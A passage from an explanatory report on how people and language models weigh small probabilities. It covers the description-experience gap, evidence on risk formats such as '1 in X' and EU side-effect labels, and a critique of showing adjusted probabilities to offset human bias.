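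The log-odds form is the easiest to interpret because it multiplies the log-odds of the stated probability by g. When g is 0.68, people treat a claim of 99.99 percent, which is 4 units from even odds, as if it were 2.72 units away, or about 99.8 percent. Each additional nine adds about two-thirds of a unit of weight instead of a whole one. Platt scaling, which corrects forecasts that are too close to 50 percent, also multiplies the log-odds, but by a number above 1.

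The table gives all three formulas the same sensitivity, 0.68.

| Stated probability | 1992 formula | Prelec | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.90% | 2.4% | 0.90% |
| 0.01% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| 1 in a million | 0.008% | 0.26% | 0.008% |

The formulas nearly agree at 10 percent, but at 1 in a million Prelec's gives about 30 times as much weight as the other two. Experiments could show which is closer to the truth, but Imai and colleagues note that experiments rarely include extreme probabilities, for practical reasons. One obstacle is that, with real money, a 1 in 10,000 chance needs a $10,000 prize to have an expected value of just one dollar. Most published weights for probabilities below 1 percent are therefore extrapolations that depend on a choice of formula the data didn't determine.

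All three formulas also leave out half of what Kahneman and Tversky said about probabilities near zero and one. They give every event with a positive probability a positive weight, so they can't describe a person who ignores an unlikely event. The smaller the probability, the larger the factor by which they multiply it. Prelec's curve would give a one-in-a-million danger a weight of about 1 in 390, and a person who treated every such danger that way would rarely get into a car.

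### Whether language models choose this way

AI systems increasingly make choices for people as well as informing them, so their own decision weights matter too. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested seven models on 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people in Vietnam, asking each question 256 times. In one pair, the safer option was a 30 percent chance of $40 and otherwise $10, and the riskier one was a 10 percent chance of $150 and otherwise $5. They fitted the 1992 formula to the models' choices. The third column below shows the decision weight that each fitted value of g gives to a 10 percent chance, the lowest in the lotteries.

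| Chooser | g | Weight of a 10% chance | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 0.685 | 17% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 19% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 16% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.867 | 13% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.896 | 12% | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.14% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.03% | Yes |

Three of the five models with an acceptable fit overweighted a 10 percent chance, though two of them did so less than people. The other two models almost ignored it. Their results may be weak evidence of how they weigh probability, because a model that nearly always picked the safer option, whatever the prize, could produce a similar value of g. The estimate of GPT-5 Mini's loss aversion, meaning how much more losses count than equal gains, was also exactly 4, apparently the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

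The instructions given to the models make the results harder to apply to ordinary use. Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive choices like those in experiments with people, so they told the open models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini reason but forbade them to calculate expected values. Without these instructions, a capable model would often calculate expected values, and doing so removes the distortion.

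Models that could choose more freely seem closer to that ideal. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely tracked expected value. Prospect theory still described eight of them best, partly because they tended to take the sure option when the expected values were equal. But expected value is a special case of prospect theory, so its better fit doesn't show that a model distorts probabilities as much as people do. The models' loss aversion was also weak. They counted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with a median of 2.25 for the students in the 1992 experiment.

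Greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model's choices less human. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic problems, including the lottery ticket and the insurance policy. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. But on questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, though they didn't test this. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

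A model's decision weights can also change with wording or an induced mood. When Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages in the riskier lotteries with words, Mistral 7B's g rose from 0.577 to 1.413, a change from overweighting small chances to underweighting them. Some of that change may come from imperfect matching, since "highly unlikely" replaced 10 percent even though the model's earlier choices had treated the phrase as about 28 percent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted Prelec curves to models' choices between sure amounts and lotteries. One of its methods of steering a model towards an emotion led to underweighting of small and moderate probabilities, with less effect on large ones.

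The fitted curves provide almost no reliable evidence of how a model would treat a 1 percent risk, because Wang and colleagues offered neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor GPT-5 Mini a lottery with a chance below 10 percent. Extended down to 1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's curve gives a weight of 2.3 percent, while GPT-5 Mini's gives less than 1 in 500,000.

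## Why the same rare outcome is overweighted in one setting and ignored in another

People who read that an outcome has a small probability tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn about it from experience often choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) illustrates it with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who looked it up would have read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. A doctor knows that figure too, but also remembers many children who were fine. Even after vaccinating 1,000 children, a doctor would have a 93 percent chance of never having seen a seizure. So the doctor and the parents could disagree about the vaccine even though they know the same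 figure.

### Reading the odds or pressing the buttons

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

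One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2 points. Like the people who preferred the insurance policy in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, most students who read the odds (64 percent) took the sure loss. Only 28 percent of those who pressed the buttons did. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The rarest outcome in the experiment had a probability of 2.5 percent, so the results provide no direct evidence about risks below 1 percent.

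The students who pressed the buttons made a median of 15 presses across the two options, and on average 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the sure loss, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, seven (54 percent) took the sure loss, not far below the 64 percent among students who read the odds. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that many students were underestimating the risk, not underweighting it, because they had seldom seen the big loss.

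### What a short run misses

The calculation behind the rule of three also gives the chance of never seeing a rare event. An event with a 1 percent chance per trial has about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of never happening in 20 independent trials, and about a 37 percent chance of never happening in 100.

| Probability of the event | Never seen in 20 trials | Never seen in 100 | Never seen in 1,000 |
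|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who has seen 100 trials would find it hard to tell the last two rows apart, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would both usually look like no risk.

Short runs of trials can lead most people to underestimate a rare event and others to overestimate it. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 20 trials of an event with a 1 percent chance. About 818 never see it, about 165 see it once and about 17 see it more than once. The average rate across the group is the correct 1 percent, but each person has seen a rate of either zero or at least 5 percent. An assistant's users could divide in the same way, with most never meeting a serious error and a few meeting one by chance and becoming far more wary than the error rate justifies.

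### How much of the gap comes from small samples

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The description-experience gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and in those problems it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was much smaller, and on one measure it nearly vanished. People who could decide when to stop sampling took a median of 20 draws, and in 36 percent of cases they chose without having seen every possible outcome.

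Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but they don't put a percentage on it. We can't calculate one by simply subtracting the gap that remains when experimenters try to remove sampling error, for example by making everyone take 100 draws. The remaining gap averaged 14.8 points but ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 across those studies, and the remedies had side effects. Wulff and colleagues also picked out the cases where the frequencies people saw happened to closely match the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases.

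Another possible cause is recency. If people give more weight to their latest draws, a rare event will have less influence even after many draws, because it probably didn't happen lately. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices and the first half only 59 percent. The wider evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later draws mattered more, two found that earlier draws did, and nine found no difference.

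Researchers disagree about the direction of the gap that remains after correcting for small samples. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues consistently found a reversal in *The reversed description-experience gap*. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems, since their study supplied many of the choices between two risky options, where Wulff and colleagues found little gap to begin with.

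Merely knowing that an outcome is possible may strongly affect how much weight people give it. In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, the gap between description and experience for rare outcomes appeared when people had never seen the rare outcome. It disappeared when they had seen every outcome at least once, and also when the experimenters told them that the outcomes they hadn't seen were possible.

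### A clean record meets a warning

The experiments above used gambles, but it seems reasonable to infer that their results apply to AI users, because the arithmetic is the same. Suppose someone has asked an assistant 100 questions without noticing a serious error, and then reads a warning that serious errors are possible. If the assistant makes a serious error in 1 percent of its answers, 37 percent of people who ask 100 questions will encounter none. By the rule of three, 100 answers without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3 percent.

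The record is still evidence, but it is weak. An assistant with an error rate of 0.1 percent would get through 100 answers without a mistake 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for one with a rate of 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so a user who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should be about 71 percent confident in the lower one, though many users would probably feel much surer.

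A record with no noticed errors is even weaker evidence, because users don't notice every error. If an assistant makes a serious error on 1 percent of questions and a user notices only one in five of those errors, there is an 82 percent chance that the user will notice none over 100 questions. The questions may also have been easy. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the quiz about charts was a poor guide to its accuracy on the analyst questions.

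A newcomer who reads the same warning has only the description, and may give it too much weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) calls warnings and personal experience two powerful but imperfect teachers. For experienced users, the information-asymmetry results suggest naming the outcome they haven't encountered. They are more likely to notice "I sometimes misquote a dose" than "AI can make mistakes", which they may take to mean the small slips they have already seen and forgiven. Giving the rate should also help, because their main error is probably underestimating the risk.

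### Overweighting as a by-product of imprecision

Small samples can explain why people ignore a rare outcome, but not why people who know its exact probability give it too much weight. They may like long shots and the peace of mind that insurance brings. Or they may process the probability imprecisely, in a way that makes small probabilities seem larger and large ones seem smaller.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) tested the second idea in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. For risk, participants named the sure amount they considered as good as a lottery, and said how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them lay within a dollar or so of that amount. They reported at least some doubt in more than 80 percent of cases. The more doubt they reported, the less their answers changed with the probability. When they reported no doubt, the median answer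 showed essentially no probability weighting.

That is a correlation, and unsure people might differ from confident ones in other ways. Enke and Graeber therefore made some problems harder by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or splitting a lottery into several stages. Both doubt and distortion increased. Difficulty can evidently produce overweighting, but this doesn't establish that it produces all the overweighting found in simple problems.

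In their model, a person has only a rough sense of the right answer and hedges it towards some middling default. On average,

$$\text{answer} = \lambda \times \text{right answer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{default}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the problem gets harder. Take a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $100, a default of $50 and a λ of 0.9. If the right answer is the expected value of $1, the person says 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $50, or $5.90. At a 99 percent chance, the same rule gives $94.10 instead of $99. One mechanism therefore accounts for both ends of the curve.

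The rule gives implausible prices at extreme probabilities if the default stays fixed. A ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $100 has an expected value of one cent, but under the rule its price would be $5.01, which few people would pay.

In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain registers a probability as a noisy signal, then combines it with expectations about which probabilities are common. If the signal were equally precise across the scale, the distortion would be largest close to 0 and 1, but in the usual weighting curve it disappears at those points. They infer that the signal is more precise near the ends. They then fitted their model to people's estimates of the share of dots of one colour, and to lottery prices and choices, without assuming any particular shape for this precision. Each time, the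 fitted model showed greater precision near 0 and 1.

Finer precision near zero would lead people to overestimate small probabilities because precision falls off towards the middle, so the error spreads further upwards than downwards. As a simplified example, suppose a reader registers "1 percent" only to within a factor of three, so that 0.33, 1 and 3 percent seem equally plausible. The average of the three is 1.4 percent. The same imprecision would turn 1 in 10,000 into about 1.4 in 10,000, whereas the $5.01 ticket implies a weight of 5 percent. Two explanations based on imprecision can thus differ by a factor of more than 300 in the weight they imply for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

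To test the role of expectations, Tong and colleagues also showed people a new set of dot pictures whose percentages clustered around two values. The expectations their model inferred followed the new pattern, while the precision near 0 and 1 stayed the same. A reader who mostly meets percentages between 10 and 90 might therefore overestimate an unfamiliar 0.01 percent, though the experiment didn't test figures in warnings.

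### The same pattern without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate people's taste for risk from the difficulty of valuing a lottery by removing the risk. Participants priced sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box opened at random. The other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, paid the average of all the boxes. In this example, the mirror pays $2.50 for certain, so a taste for risk can't justify any other price. Yet participants overpriced mirrors with few full boxes and underpriced mirrors with many, about as strongly as they did with lotteries. People who showed the pattern more in one version also tended to show it more in the other.

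In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply that the experiment confused people. Their main evidence appears on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Twenty-one percent valued a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments. Among the quarter who made no errors, the median participant priced mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

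Confusion can also look like overweighting. Someone who picks a price between $0 and $25 at random will usually overprice a 10 percent chance of $25 and underprice a 90 percent chance. Asking people to choose between two options avoids this bias, because random answers only push the result towards an even split. Data Colada describes a new experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, in which people made such choices and treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

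In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the pattern survives among participants who made no errors when measured by the mean instead of the median, and that nonparametric tests also support it. The mean is weak evidence, because a minority of random answers can shift it without changing the median. The critics have the better case against the strong claim that complexity explains most of the pattern. If people who understood the task valued the riskless version correctly and still overvalued the long shot, something about risk itself probably matters. Oprea's lotteries had probabilities of 10 to 90 percent, so the dispute doesn't settle how people treat a 1 in 10,000 chance.

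### What each explanation implies for a message

If people overweight rare outcomes as a matter of preference, rewording a warning will change little. A patient who fully understands that the chance of a reaction is 1 in 10,000 will still give up a useful drug to avoid it, just as someone who likes lotteries will still buy a ticket after hearing the odds. If people overweight rare outcomes because their sense of the probability is imprecise, a clearer message should bring the patient's choice closer to what the probability justifies.

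The imprecision accounts suggest somewhat different improvements. If the patient has trouble turning a number into a decision, as Enke and Graeber's results suggest, the assistant should help with that step, for example by comparing the drug's risk with the risk of leaving the illness untreated. The least certain patients should benefit most from this help. If the patient has trouble registering the number itself, as Tong and colleagues propose, showing other risks of similar size may help the patient come to expect small figures.

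*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that people judge an action by imagining some of its outcomes, and that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probabilities warrant. Giving people a better number might not correct this. A patient who keeps picturing a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients may also need to hear what happens to the other 9,999.

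The most direct evidence that clearer presentation can improve how people weigh probabilities comes from Oprea and Vieider (2024). According to Imai and colleagues, whose team includes Vieider, Oprea and Vieider gave people a full description of each option together with samples drawn from it. The samples added no information to the description, but people stopped responding too weakly to probability, and their choices came close to what standard economic theory predicts. If the weak response had come from a fixed taste for long shots, the samples should not have changed it.

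The result also suggests another explanation for the gap that remains once sampling error is removed. Perhaps it remains because people who read the probability overweight it, while people who sample enough weigh it about right.

However, redundant samples would be risky for extreme probabilities. If a drug causes a reaction in 1 in 10,000 patients, twenty draws from its record would show no reaction 99.8 percent of the time, and could persuade a worried patient to ignore the risk altogether. An honest demonstration would need tens of thousands of draws, or a format that shows that many cases at once.

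Nobody has a dependable way to tell whether a particular person's overweighting is a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in experiments on risky choice. One tests for specific misconceptions, another measures people's confidence in their choices, much as Enke and Graeber did, and a third checks for the same pattern in a task where it is clearly wrong, as Oprea did. The methods identified different choices as improvable. An assistant can present a risk clearly without resolving this, because a clear message corrects any confusion a patient has and leaves them free to act on a real preference.

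## Number formats for rare risks, and whether to adjust a number for the listener

An assistant can write the risk of a drug reaction as 0.01 percent, 1 in 10,000 or 10 in 100,000, draw it as one coloured dot among 10,000, or compare it to the chance of guessing a stranger's four-digit PIN on the first try. All five describe the same risk correctly, but some make it look bigger than others do. Some researchers propose showing people a different number, chosen so that they will act as though they had weighed the true one correctly.

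### The "1 in X" effect

Pighin and others found that people who read "1 in 12" judged a medical risk to be greater, and worried about it more, than people who read "10 in 120". *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five repeats of the experiment, three of which found no significant difference. When the old and new results were pooled, giving 11 comparisons with 1,131 people, the average difference was 0.42 standard deviations, which is a real but modest effect.

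The choice of ratio format can also change decisions. Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, ran three experiments with 1,912 British adults. In the first, people imagined that they had booked a trip to Kenya and read that the risk of malaria was either "1 in 13" or "10 in 130". In the other two, they imagined that a doctor had recommended steroids with a 5 percent risk of side effects such as depression. Overall, the "1 in X" format multiplied the odds of cancelling the trip or refusing the steroids by 1.32, which would raise a refusal rate of 25 percent to about 31 percent. The first two experiments found odds ratios of 1.45 and 1.61, so the third must have found a weaker effect. The third had the largest sample, and people decided on a later page than the one stating the risk, as patients often do in real life.

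The format has less influence when people answer with a number. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, asked 975 people about the risk of catching various diseases abroad. The format clearly affected answers on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". In four experiments with numerical answers, the difference always went in the same direction but was statistically significant in only one. Sirota and colleagues advise health professionals to use "1 in X" with great caution, although it is the most common format on the British National Health Service's website.

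Risks look smaller as percentages than as frequencies such as "1 in x". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100" than for a percentage, 13 points higher for "x in 1000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". The effect also occurs outside medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 76.5 percent of people who read a growth rate as "1 in X" called it high or very high, compared with 54.1 percent of those who read a percentage.

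There is little evidence about extreme probabilities. The smallest risk in the COVID-19 comparison was 0.1 percent, and the gap between formats may already have been shrinking there. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* included risks of 0.1 and 0.01 percent, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between formats for risks that small.

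Some evidence favours "1 in X". Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009) reports that 285 visitors to its patient website understood "one in five people may have side effects" better than "20 per cent" or words such as "common". One in five is easy to convert, whereas Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon chose awkward ratios such as 1 in 13 to discourage people from calculating. A round figure such as 1 in 10,000 may therefore be less misleading than their results suggest. For a single rare risk, "1 in X" is probably the best plain format, because "0.01 percent" is easy to misread by a decimal place.

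### Neglected denominators

An older finding seems to contradict the "1 in X" effect. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* reports that Denes-Raj and Epstein found most people preferred drawing from an urn with 8 winning balls in 100 to drawing from one with 1 in 10. The usual explanation is that people notice the eight winning balls and neglect the total. If so, "10 in 100,000" should look bigger than "1 in 10,000", but the "1 in X" effect predicts the opposite.

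Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon point out that people in the older experiments compared two ratios, whereas those in the "1 in X" experiments judged one ratio alone. Someone who asks an AI assistant about one of a drug's side effects sees one ratio, but someone who asks about all of them sees several and may compare the wrong parts of those ratios.

Using the same denominator throughout should prevent that mistake. In an example from the University of North Carolina, 14,000 of every 100,000 patients on a medicine get a dry mouth, 7,000 get headaches and two suffer muscle damage. As separate ratios, these would be about 1 in 7, 1 in 14 and 1 in 50,000, so the rarest harm would have the biggest number. The denominator has to be large enough to give a whole number of patients for the rarest outcome, since out of 1,000 patients, 0.02 would suffer muscle damage.

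According to *Creating a Conversation*, several systematic reviews found that graphs of frequencies with a common denominator convey risk accurately. This only indirectly supports using a common denominator, because the graphs may help for other reasons.

Every format also needs to state who is being counted and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for not specifying the group. The period matters just as much for a rare risk. If a daily pill carries an independent risk of 0.01 percent per dose, the risk over a year is about 3.6 percent.

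### Dots and familiar comparisons

In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found medical data easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies, and their judgements responded more to differences in probability when they saw icons. A grid of 100 rows of 100 dots can show a risk of 1 in 10,000 on one screen, including the 9,999 people who don't have the reaction. One in a million would need 1,000 rows of 1,000 dots, which leaves about one pixel per dot on many phones.

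Familiar comparisons have less evidence supporting them, and none of the trials described here tested them. The PIN comparison is exact and unlikely to upset anyone. A comparison with dying in a car crash evokes the reader's feelings about driving. It is also fair only if the two risks cover the same period and a similar harm, which would rule out using it for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rash.

### Europe's side-effect labels

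In 1998, the European Commission recommended five labels for the frequency of side effects in medicine leaflets. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials that compared these labels with numbers. The last column shows how much higher people's estimates were, on average, when they read the label instead of the number.

| Label | Patients affected | Extra estimate with the label (points) |
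|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 31.5 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35.4 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11.2 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | – |

Berry, Knapp and Raynor raised the problem early, in a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*. In four studies with more than 750 people, the labels led to what they called "gross overestimation of risk". They advised against using the labels in leaflets until researchers knew more about how patients interpret them.

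Knapp and colleagues then tested 120 heart patients taking statins. Each patient read about one side effect, with its frequency given as either a label or a number. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report the average estimates.

| Side effect | Label | Stated number | Estimate from the label | Estimate from the number |
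|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The average estimate for "rare" was 450 times the true risk. Patients who read the number did far better, but their average was still about 50 times the true risk. A few very high guesses can inflate these averages. In a group of 30, a single answer of 62 percent would raise the average to 2.1 percent even if everyone else repeated 0.04 percent.

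Many people still misjudge a risk after reading the number. Büchter and colleagues report that between 9 and 50 percent of participants in the number groups gave the correct probability. People who read numbers also said they would be more likely to take the medicine, though for rare side effects the difference was only 0.39 on a six-point scale. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and most participants were imagining that they were ill.

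Other words don't seem to solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "rarely" to mean 7.5 percent and "almost never" to mean 9.9 percent. They suggest that no verbal label may be suitable for rare side effects.

Patients come closer to the official meanings when they see a range of frequencies and choose a label for each. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 42 percent correctly labelled 1 in 20,000 "very rare". For 1 in 4,000, 24 percent chose the official label, "rare", and 34 percent chose "uncommon". Seeing several frequencies together probably shows people how small the risks are better than a leaflet that says only "rare".

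### Adding the number to the label

European guidelines now combine a verbal label with a number, as in "very common, may affect more than 1 in 10 people". This is worse than using the number alone. Yang and colleagues describe a 339-person trial of information about the cancer drug paclitaxel, in which adding the label raised people's estimates for every side effect, significantly so for four of them. Knapp, who led the trial, told the University of York that it was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online, but that it was well designed.

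Giving a number alongside a verbal label may not improve much on the label alone. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ … expectations?* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which adding the number may not have made people's estimates more accurate. The label's everyday meaning seems to pull estimates away from the number.

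These results seem to conflict with the finding that people estimated more accurately from "unlikely (20% chance)" than from the number alone. This is probably because most people already take "unlikely" to mean about 20 percent, so the word reinforces the number. Most people take "rare" to mean a risk many times higher than 1 in 1,000, so the two conflict when a leaflet pairs them. An assistant should therefore add a word only if readers would take it to mean roughly the same as the number, which rules out most words for risks below 1 percent.

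Webster and colleagues asked 1,003 adults in England how likely they would be to have a side effect if they took a new drug, using labels that combined words with frequencies. For "very rare (up to 1 in 10,000)", 71.5 percent said "very unlikely", but 13 percent thought they had at least an even chance of having it. People with no academic qualifications thought a side effect with this label was much more likely than graduates did, though only 44 people had no qualifications. For "very common" side effects, education made no significant difference.

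Exact frequencies may also work better than ranges. Yang and colleagues describe another trial, with 134 people, in which exact frequencies improved estimates for two of four side effects of the drug tamoxifen. "Up to 1 in 10,000" is an especially loose range because it has no lower limit. An assistant that knows the rate should give that instead of a range.

### Showing a different number

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, propose adjusting the displayed number to offset people's probability weighting. If people treat a stated 90 percent as 80 percent, a system that estimates 80 percent should display 90. They calculate the number to display by inverting the 1992 weighting formula, with g set to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States.

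They tested the idea with forecasts of rain in Australia and of whether borrowers would repay loans, both from neural networks. Each participant saw one of five kinds of display:

- the network's raw probabilities
- calibrated probabilities, corrected using past outcomes
- calibrated probabilities with the weighting adjustment
- raw probabilities with the weighting adjustment
- probabilities like those in the third display, but paired with random outcomes

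In the rain experiment, 150 American online workers, 30 per display, each saw 20 forecasts. After each forecast, they rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity from 1 to 5, learned whether it had rained, and then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. In the loan experiment, 175 people, 35 per display, played bank officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the forecast and could change their rating. They could gain or lose up to 10 cents per loan.

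Nizri and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings followed the forecasts. In both experiments, the average correlation was highest when people saw calibrated probabilities with the weighting adjustment. The advantage over each other display was statistically significant, except over the adjusted raw probabilities in the loan experiment. Calibration alone made almost no difference. Reported trust was lowest with random outcomes and didn't differ significantly among the other four displays.

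People can follow a forecast more closely without deciding better. Someone whose ratings were always one step too high could still have a perfect correlation with the forecasts. The adjustment also moves forecasts away from 50 percent, and a wider spread can raise a correlation even if the formula behind it is wrong. The display with random outcomes had a similar spread, but it doesn't rule this out because people could see its forecasts failing and had good reason to ignore them. A better control would use a formula unrelated to prospect theory to spread the forecasts equally widely.

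### The adjustment near zero and one

The weighting formula has no simple exact inverse, so Nizri and colleagues use an approximation. For a true probability p, the displayed number is

$$\frac{p^{1/g}}{\left(p^{1/g} + (1-p)^{1/g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

With g at 0.71, 1/g is about 1.408. For a true probability of 1 percent, the numerator is 0.00152 and the denominator is 0.982, which gives 0.00155, or about 0.16 percent. The last column below comes from solving the weighting formula numerically instead.

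| True probability | Displayed, by their formula | Displayed, by the exact inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00023% | 0.00023% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 100.4% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 100.05% | 99.996% |

The formula gives values above 100 percent for any true probability above about 90.6 percent. If an app capped these at 100 percent, it would present a loan with a 9 percent chance of default as certain to be repaid. Nizri and colleagues report that their approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average, but as with expected calibration error, an average in percentage points can hide serious errors near certainty.

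The exact inverse never exceeds 100 percent, but it would still display a true 99 percent as 99.9 percent. Anyone who kept a record would find ten times as many errors as the displayed confidence implied. It would also display the risk of a drug reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 as about 1 in 430,000.

The adjusted figure for a rare risk also depends heavily on g. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would become about 1 in 3.6 million if g is 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains, but 1 in 100,000 if g is 0.8. The curve was never meant for probabilities this small, so there is no good basis for choosing between these figures.

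### Whether only the decision matters

A defender of the adjustment could reply that forecasts are meant to help people decide. If readers reliably make a bad choice when given the true number and a good one when given an adjusted number, the adjusted number serves them better. Every format influences readers, so giving the literal figure isn't neutral either.

This reply would be reasonable if the number were used for only one decision and the system knew how the reader weighed probabilities, but people reuse numbers. A patient might repeat "1 in 430,000" to a doctor, or find "1 in 10,000" in the leaflet and conclude that one of the figures is wrong. If a health service relied on the adjusted figure when treating 430,000 people, it would expect one reaction and see about 43.

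Readers also differ too much for one adjustment to suit them all. For people who show no probability weighting, like the typical participant without doubts in Enke and Graeber's experiments, displaying 0.16 percent for a 1 percent risk would understate the risk more than sixfold. Other people already ignore small risks, and a smaller number would encourage them to keep doing so. Nizri and colleagues suggest estimating g for each subject or group of users, but a group average would still be wrong for many members.

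The patient may also overweight the risk because they dread the reaction, rather than by mistake. Giving them a smaller number would then override that preference without telling them.

An assistant should keep the number accurate but adapt how it presents it. It can use a common denominator for a list of side effects, show a grid of dots to someone who struggles with figures, or say how many people stay well. Yang and colleagues describe a placebo trial in which 54.5 percent of people blamed the tablet for symptoms after reading the standard negative wording, compared with 39.2 percent after positive wording. Presentation can also mislead, for instance if an assistant gives harms as percentages and benefits as "1 in X". But if the number is accurate, a reader can check it and convert it to another format.

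### Accurate and inaccurate confidence scores

The same question arises when a system reports confidence in its own answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's final decisions. Two later studies suggest that inaccurate confidence more often does harm.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles this pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when it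 came with high confidence, and to reject right advice when it came with low confidence.

This test mainly measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though Fregosi and colleagues describe it as a test of calibration. A well-calibrated system will still give some wrong answers with high confidence. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

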